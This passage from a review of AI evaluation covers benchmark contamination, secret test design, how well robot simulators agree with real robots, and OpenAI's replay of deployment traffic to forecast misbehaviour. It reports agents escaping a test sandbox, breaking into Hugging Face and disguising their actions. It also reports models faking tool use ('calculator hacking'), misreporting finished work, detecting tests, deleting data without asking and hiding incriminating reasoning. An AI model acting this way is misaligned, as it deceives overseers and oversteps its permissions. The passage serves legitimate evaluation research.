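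Xiao and Cheng's second check is less vulnerable, because it used newly written questions instead of paraphrases. The correlation with the original ranking was still 0.972 overall, though it fell to 0.862 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Other studies have found scores inflated more for some models than for others. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, in which contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much for an 8-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter one. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K, on which accuracy dropped by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others.

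This evidence supports broad rankings of the older open models that Xiao and Cheng studied. It doesn't show which of two current models is better when their scores differ by a few points, and it gives no reason to accept either score as accurate. New private questions are better evidence for absolute scores than paraphrases are, and GIM's baseline should let researchers measure score inflation as its public problems spread.

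### Why each run needs its own record

A benchmark's creators can say whether they published the items or where the source material came from, but not whether an agent found an answer during someone else's test. That depends on the model, the harness and what the agent could access at the time, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record acquired contamination for each run.

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents' access to the correct fixes can vary between runs. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, reports that the model's developers altered the benchmark's official environment so that agents couldn't read the fixes in the projects' change logs. Evaluators who used the unaltered environment may have left those fixes readable. According to Morph's account of the scores published by Deng and colleagues, the maintainers of one popular harness closed a similar loophole in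 March 2026. Two scores for the same model on the same problems could therefore reflect different access to the fixes, depending on the harness version.

Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators mark each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. "Unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could find out, nobody checked, or the evaluator knows but can't say. For acquired contamination, they ask whether the agent had network access, whether anyone removed answers from the environment or read the transcripts, and whether anything outside the test environment monitored its boundary. If an evaluator blocked the internet and read the transcripts but didn't monitor the boundary, the right entry is "unknown".

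The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, shows why this standard is so strict. OpenAI had relaxed the agents' safeguards for the test, and agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages with one another. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They estimated that agents had disguised some of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, so the transcripts alone were not enough to establish whether the isolation had held.

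OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on whether the break-in gave the agents any answers. OpenAI initially said the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions and found ways to reach information they could cheat with. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and found no connection between the systems they entered and the test's targets. Both agree that agents had worked out answers another way, without breaking in. According to OpenAI, most agents had done so, and the method could be recovered from code that the benchmark's creators had published. The investigators didn't examine what the agents finally submitted, so it isn't known whether any reported score was affected.

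An evaluator who had recorded only "agents escaped" would have missed the difference between learning the answer and manipulating the scorer. Learning the answer is acquired contamination, which calls for better isolation and a cleaner environment, while manipulating the scorer calls for a better grader. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording the two separately, along with any breach of the boundary. They treat the incident only as an existence proof.

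### Who checks a secret test

OpenAI could find the broken problems in SWE-Bench Pro's public set because it could read them. Deng and colleagues built the private commercial problems by a similar process, so some probably have similar faults, but outsiders can't check. If a larger share of the private problems were impossible to solve, models would score lower on them, and the public scores would look contaminated even if they weren't.

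The organisation that keeps a test secret may also have an interest in the result. Scale runs private leaderboards called SEAL and sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data might resemble the test tasks (distributional contamination), which would give Scale's customers an advantage even if no question leaked. They don't show that this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the tasks.

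Secret or constantly changing questions don't prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the highest score. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest of their noisy scores would, on average, be about two standard errors too high.

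Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring thresholds, and making its design public. The design covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders could then challenge the reasoning behind a test without seeing its questions, and independent auditors could examine the private content.

The SAT, an American university entrance exam, already works roughly like this. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's face recognition tests are another precedent. NIST, which has no product to sell, keeps the test images from vendors, often even after the test is over, but publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias.

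Neither precedent fits language models perfectly. A student remembers only a few exam questions, but a developer's server can store every question it receives. Face recognition vendors submit their algorithms to NIST, whereas developers of closed language models usually offer access only through their own servers. NIST's new programme avoids this problem for developers willing to hand over a model.

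Some people reject the compromise. Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours people with inside access, and that benchmark creators should continually add new questions to deal with contamination. Supporters of full secrecy think that even a published design helps developers game the test. Truong and colleagues answer both groups with case studies and economic theory, but they don't compare the three approaches in an experiment.

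In the July incident, the agents didn't need a leaked answer key because they could work out the answers from published code. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates test items so that other evaluators can make new ones. The incident suggests that this is safe only if the procedure also depends on something evaluators keep secret, such as the random numbers used to generate each item.

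## Simulators checked against real robots

Robotics offers some of the clearest paired evidence because researchers can run the same control program, called a policy, in a simulator and on a real robot. A policy takes in camera images and usually a written instruction, and outputs movements. Real trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, so a trustworthy simulator would save a lot of work. Some simulators combine a physics engine with a 3D copy of a real scene. Others are world models, which are neural networks that generate what the robot's cameras would show after each movement.

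*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's results in the two. A simulator can have a small performance gap without copying the real environment exactly. Which gap matters depends on the claim being made.

### Three measures of agreement

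Suppose researchers measure the success rates of several policies both in simulation and on real robots. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line, and it is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

Neither measure shows how costly a ranking mistake would be. The team behind SIMPLER, an early simulator for testing real-world policies, therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For n policies with real success rates R, it is

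MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j),

where V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misordering, measured by the real difference in success. Zero is a perfect result.

Here is a hypothetical case with three policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Worst violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
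| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The simulator wrongly ranks C above B. Their real rates differ by 0.05, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.033. The Pearson correlation is 0.91, but the rank correlation is only 0.5 because a single swap has a large effect when there are only three policies. None of the three measures reflects that the simulated rates are 20 to 30 points too low. A team that wants the best policy will correctly choose A, but a team that needs at least 70% success will wrongly reject A because its simulated rate is 50%.

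A low MMRV can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. If the policies' real-world success rates are all within five percentage points of one another, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator reverses the whole order.

### What the paired studies found

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested a world model made by fine-tuning Veo, a video generator, on recordings of robots at work. They compared eight variants of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, covering five tasks for a two-armed robot. Each simulated attempt started from images of the real scene. The model generated eight seconds of video from four camera views while the policy reacted to the video, and people judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The simulated results ranked the policies accurately and correlated strongly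 with the real results, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers also edited the starting images to add a new background, a distracting soft toy or an unfamiliar object, and then built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the model predicted fairly well which changes would harm performance most (Pearson 0.86, MMRV 0.06). It was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly on them.

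Some uses of a simulator, such as showing that a policy can behave in a certain way, don't depend on success rates. In one generated video, a policy told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers confirmed that both behaviours were possible by reproducing them on a real robot with props.

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator reconstructed in 3D from a short video of a workspace. It compared three types of policy on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate. On both tasks, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, and the Pearson correlations between simulated and real success rates were 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, except for one policy whose simulated and real rates were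 the same.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would be right one time in six. Each real success rate came from 15 trials, so one extra success adds about 7 percentage points. The gaps between simulated and real rates therefore amount to one or two trials for each policy, although their consistent direction suggests that the simulator did underestimate real success.

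*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), which uses a cheap 3D-printed arm, shows an error in the other direction. Each of five policies ran with the same weights in a simulator and on the real arm, with objects in the same 45 layouts. One of the five was an agent in which a language model wrote code and used another of the policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

| Policy | Simulated successes out of 45 | Real successes out of 45 | Simulator too high by |
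| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 9 points |

The simulator ranked the five policies in the same order as the real arm, so the MMRV is zero, but the 95% interval runs up to 0.169. Part of the uncertainty comes from the real ranking, where π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single success, compared with 11 in the simulator. Hickok concludes that comparisons between policies transfer and that simulated rates are an upper bound on real ones. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the order transferred but the size of the differences did not, and a sixth policy could still do better on the real arm than in the simulator.

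The direction of the error may depend partly on where a policy learned its task, since policies may do better in the kind of environment they trained in. Sato and colleagues trained theirs on real demonstrations for this comparison, and DeepMind's policies also learned from real robots, but Hickok fine-tuned the learned policies only on simulated demonstrations. Hickok also gives another reason, that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

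Simulators also ranked policies mostly correctly in two other studies. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real results on seven tasks with five types of policy, and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether its simulator could identify the better of two policies, and the simulator agreed with the real robots in eight of nine comparisons. The paper rightly states that it does not claim to match absolute success rates.

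### Why a ranking can survive bad levels

The explanation is simple subtraction. If the simulator's error for a policy is its real success minus its simulated success, then for any two policies

real difference − simulated difference = error for the first − error for the second.

An error that both policies share cancels out when they are compared. In the hypothetical case, the simulator scored A and B each 30 points too low, so it got the 20-point difference between them right. It scored C only 20 points too low, and that 10-point difference in error was enough to put C above B in simulation.

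*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a more general version of this result and tests it on two standard control tasks, one with a running figure and one with a walking figure. The "real" environment is itself a physics simulator, and the simulator under test is a learned model of it. The model's ranking of 45 policies per task was close to the true one, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80 on Kendall's measure, which is based on how many pairs of policies are in the right order.

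They expected errors to cancel best between policies saved at different points of one training run, which should behave alike. On the walking task, as expected, the model misordered only 4.4% of such pairs, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the running task, it misordered pairs from the same run more often, so similarity between policies isn't a reliable sign that a simulator will rank them correctly.

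### Improving the agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compared three existing simulators on the same five policies, using 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The nine tabletop tasks included picking things up, rotating them and opening drawers or doors. The researchers also changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object to be handled, one at a time.

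| Simulator | Average rank correlation with reality | Average MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.128 |

The averages don't show how much the results varied by type of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. On real robots, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced that pattern, but in VLA-Arena new layouts did the most harm. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail for the same reasons they fail in reality. That is sensible, though a comparison of three simulators is thin evidence for it. Each policy also had only five real attempts per task and type of change, so some of the simulators' apparent errors may be due to noise in the real rankings.

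The study briefly fine-tunes each policy on demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there, so that the policy doesn't fail merely because the simulator's graphics and physics are unfamiliar. This raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved its MMRV to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes hurt a policy most, perhaps because the policies had overfitted to its simple scenes.

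The researchers chose the best amount of fine-tuning by comparing results with real trials of the same five policies, so a fairer test would use new policies. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so the simulator and the real trial test different policies unless the robot runs the fine-tuned version.

*PolaRiS* (2025), another simulator, uses a similar step, in which a little simulated data is mixed into a policy's training. The data needn't come from the test scenes. When Ranawaka and colleagues tested policies in PolaRiS without that step, the average Pearson correlation was more than 0.59 lower than for their own simulator. A report that cites a simulator's published correlation should therefore say whether the evaluators adapted their policies as the published study did.

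### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

A simulator with the wrong levels can still help to estimate a real success rate if researchers pair some of its results with real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this formula:

estimated real success = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

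Suppose a policy averages 0.50 in a thousand simulated scenes. Researchers also set up 60 scenes in the laboratory, where the policy averages 0.66, compared with 0.48 in the simulated versions of the same scenes. The estimated real-world average is 0.50 + (0.66 − 0.48) = 0.68. This is slightly higher than the 0.66 measured in the laboratory because the 60 scenes were a little harder than usual, judging by the simulator.

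How much precision the method adds depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. Most of the estimate's uncertainty comes from the differences between paired real and simulated scores, so the method improves precision only if those differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real scores, so ρ must be above 0.5, however many simulations the researchers add.

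The experiments roughly fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for incomplete attempts. For a policy trained on a single task, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulations, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have taken about 80 tests to reach the same precision, so the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

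That last case shows why ranking policies correctly isn't enough for this purpose. A simulator can do that and still fail to predict which objects a given policy will drop.

The confidence intervals are valid under a few conditions:

- The scenes are independent random draws from the situations that the claim covers.
- The researchers choose at random which of those scenes to test for real.
- They convert every scene into its simulated version in the same way.
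- Scores have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.

An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wide, but the interval is still valid. The first condition is the hard one, and the experiments met it only approximately. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took most of their simulated objects from a public library and assumed that these resembled the real ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to tasks that need finer handling.

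The method also works outside robotics. A company could run a coding agent's patches through automatic tests and ask maintainers to review a random sample of them. The test score for all the patches, plus the average difference between the maintainers' verdicts and the test results in the sample, would estimate the acceptance rate for all the patches. METR's study of maintainers collected such pairs of verdicts and test results. But its reviewers came from three chosen projects, so its patches were not a random sample of SWE-bench Verified, and the correction could not give a valid interval for the whole benchmark.

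### When a new policy arrives

A correction applies only to the policy that supplied the pairs. In Hickok's study, subtracting the average error of 21 points would have left GR00T N1.7 about 10 points too high and MolmoAct2 about 12 too low. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

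The original SIMPLER paper showed that the simulator could rank real-world policies, but its average rank correlation was only 0.40 in the June 2026 comparison. That comparison used a different robot and different tasks as well as new policies, so the new policies may not fully explain the low correlation.

A world model's errors can also depend on how good the policy is. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model that underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), other world models overrated weak policies, because the generated video sometimes showed the robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. Both studies compared the world models with ordinary simulators, not real robots. Errors like these would still be awkward for developers, who mostly want to know whether their newest and strongest policy is better than the last.

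A simulator can predict the correct success rate but show the wrong cause of failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with ordinary simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one example, a robot collecting laundry picked up a cloth and dropped it. In the generated version, it tried to pick up the basket instead. Both count as failures, but a developer who saw only the generated version would try to fix the robot's planning rather than its grip. The team also chose pairs of slightly different scenes where a policy's success rate dropped sharply from one to the other. On one set of tasks, 95.2% of the world models' predictions understated the drop.

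Some simulators leave out a type of failure on purpose. In the simulator built by Nishizawa and colleagues, an object sticks to the gripper once both fingers touch it. This avoids a known fault in the physics engine but also removes most failures caused by slipping. The omission doesn't distort the ranking of policies that slip equally often, but it would make a new policy with a weak grip look better than it is.

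Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies for each of two tasks, trained them further inside the learned model, and ran them again in the original environment. Average scores in the environment fell by 22 points (not percentage points) on one task and 29 on the other, while scores in the model fell by only 5 and 17. One policy's score fell from 329 to 150 in the environment but rose from 372 to 373 in the model. The model failed to reproduce most of the decline, but the policies hadn't learned to earn inflated scores from it, since their average scores there fell too.

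This is good evidence that a simulator can rank one set of policies well and then fail on policies derived directly from them, though only for learned models of two simulated tasks. Similarly, *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that even small differences between a simulator and real robots can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better real performance. The paper tests in many automatically generated scenes, which makes overfitting harder.

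A few real trials may not reveal the failure. In the stress test, Ariq and Ahmad's procedure detected none of the failures with two or four checks in the original environment. With eight, it detected two-thirds of them on the running task and none on the walking task. Their statistical rule was very cautious, and a less strict one would probably have detected more. But a team that trains its policies in a simulator should plan more than eight new real trials for each important version.

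## Replaying production traffic before release

Unlike robotics teams, a chatbot developer has a record of millions of real situations that its product has already faced. It can show those conversations to an unreleased model and see how the model would have replied. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these replies to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and then checks the forecasts against real traffic after release. The test therefore takes its tasks from production traffic and reconstructs the rest of the production environment.

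### The five steps

1. **Sample.** Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Replay.** The new model writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble production.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
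4. **Forecast.** A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast for it.
5. **Check.** After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and researchers compare the two rates.

Each simulation covers a single reply. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but preliminary experiments showed no meaningful improvement. Any earlier replies in a conversation come from the old model, so the new model continues a conversation it didn't start.

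### What the study covered

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The results therefore describe ordinary consumer chat.

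The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming unfinished work was finished, and stating in written reasoning that the conversation was a test. All were rare, with GPT-5.4's real rates ranging from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real outcomes already existed, and used GPT-5 only as the starting point. For GPT-5.4, the stricter test, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The second set came after the release but was still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

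### One category from start to finish

The "hate" category covers abusive or violent content aimed at protected groups. While GPT-5.2 was in service, the grader flagged 17.8 of every 100,000 real replies. When GPT-5.4 generated new replies to users in GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 25.1, which served as the forecast. GPT-5.4's real rate after release was 39.0. The forecast correctly predicted a rise but was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a rate too low by a factor of 2.2.

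Chance doesn't explain the shortfall. A rate of 25.1 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations is around 50 flagged replies, which gives a 95% range of roughly 18 to 32.

Some of the shortfall was predictable because GPT-5.2's hate rate had also been too low in simulation, at 14.3 compared with a real rate of 17.8. If the simulation understated GPT-5.4's rate by the same factor, the corrected forecast would be 25.1 × 17.8 / 14.3 ≈ 31, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0. This is a multiplicative version of the correction that robotics researchers make with paired trials. Williams and colleagues scored the uncorrected rates, but they predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing two simulations, which also cancels shared errors.

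The researchers took a third forecast from Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI safety test made of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the hate prompts, up from 2.1% for GPT-5.2. These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in real use, so the researchers fitted a line relating test scores to real rates for the three earlier models, which gave a forecast of 18.6 for GPT-5.4.

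### Predicting the direction of change

Across three releases, the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. When the misalignment categories are included, the simulation was correct 84% of the time. Challenging Prompts has no scores for those categories.

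The two methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases, and three of the five concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted that prediction as wrong each time. This is a weakness of the prompts, since a test that every model passes can't show a change. But in the ten cases outside extremism, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven.

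Developers don't know before a release which rates will change, so they need to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. The published rates for disallowed content give a rough answer. In 12 cases, the simulation predicted that a rate would rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 10 of them the rate moved in the predicted direction. The predicted size of the change was less reliable. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80%, but it fell by about 10%.

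### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and real rates across all 60 combinations of category and release. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors can be roughly ten times as large.

Much of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts in the published table have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. GPT-5.2's old rates, used unchanged as a forecast, have a correlation of about 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

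The registered test also gave no support for Williams and colleagues' prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as support). Results varied widely between individual categories.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast wrong by | Unchanged rate wrong by |
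| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The registered test gives most weight to large errors on common behaviours, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With so few categories behind it, the result shows only that the simulation wasn't measurably better than assuming no change, not that it was worse.

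The simulation had a smaller error than the unchanged-rate forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI reasonably emphasizes the first group in its announcement, because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release. But the comparison in that group favours the simulation, because the unchanged-rate forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category.

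The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, with lower errors in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the corrections, the blind April forecasts gave p = 0.006. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, gave p = 0.13. The Challenging Prompts forecasts were also a weak baseline, since a line through three earlier models is a poor basis for a forecast. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts, and the line gave a rate of 0.7 when the real rate was 11.4.

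### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in this ChatGPT traffic. Judging by a simulation run afterwards, their automated audit would have found it before release. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns only one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new.

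Finding a behaviour is easier than measuring its rate. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast was for a large drop, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered users from its own real conversations. This splits the error in two:

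forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

The first factor is the conversation-sample error, since the model and the simulated environment are the same and only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the environment differs. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

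With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The conversation sample can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error in calculator hacking, and the environment must account for the rest, a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test ran the model on different software from production, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking would also be sensitive to how the simulated browser behaves.

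The choice of conversations mattered less partly because the GPT-5 models were released close together, so people's requests had little time to change. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models then. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

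A developer can estimate the environment error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports this test on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, which is welcome but not very reassuring given the earlier 21-fold underestimate.

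### Whether the model notices

In an ordinary chat, the new model reads a real person's words before it replies, so there is little to suggest a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy judge whether each conversation was real or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

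GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. "Metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment evaluations and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. So if GPT-5.2 behaved differently under test, replayed chats would distort its behaviour much less than traditional evaluations.

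### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and live services. Testers often cannot recreate the original state of all these resources, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. To test this, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees that had originally run with GPT-5.4. They gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time where it could run commands, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real version of a turn over the simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the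 time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is close to chance.

The researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% may be inflated. In later system cards, with a newer judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Forecasts for internal coding work look useful, though OpenAI has published less about their accuracy. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' use of the model. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both models and flagged 34 actions of at least that severity by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is very unlikely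 to be due to chance.

But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's 42.6%, because several models had produced the original traffic. That figure, however, measures what GPT-5.6 Sol could detect as the judge, and Astra may notice more. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though this doesn't rule out unstated awareness. The flags also came from judging the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, so Astra may have fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

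### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by guessing.

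The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of its sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to its real-world rate. Across five OpenAI models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real-world rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. An outsider could use these forecasts to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a problem's rate.

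Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll found that these errors were about 37 times as large as those in other categories. The average error across all misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6, so the two figures must average errors differently, and a few extreme misses may explain much of the 37. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average misalignment error only to a factor of 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

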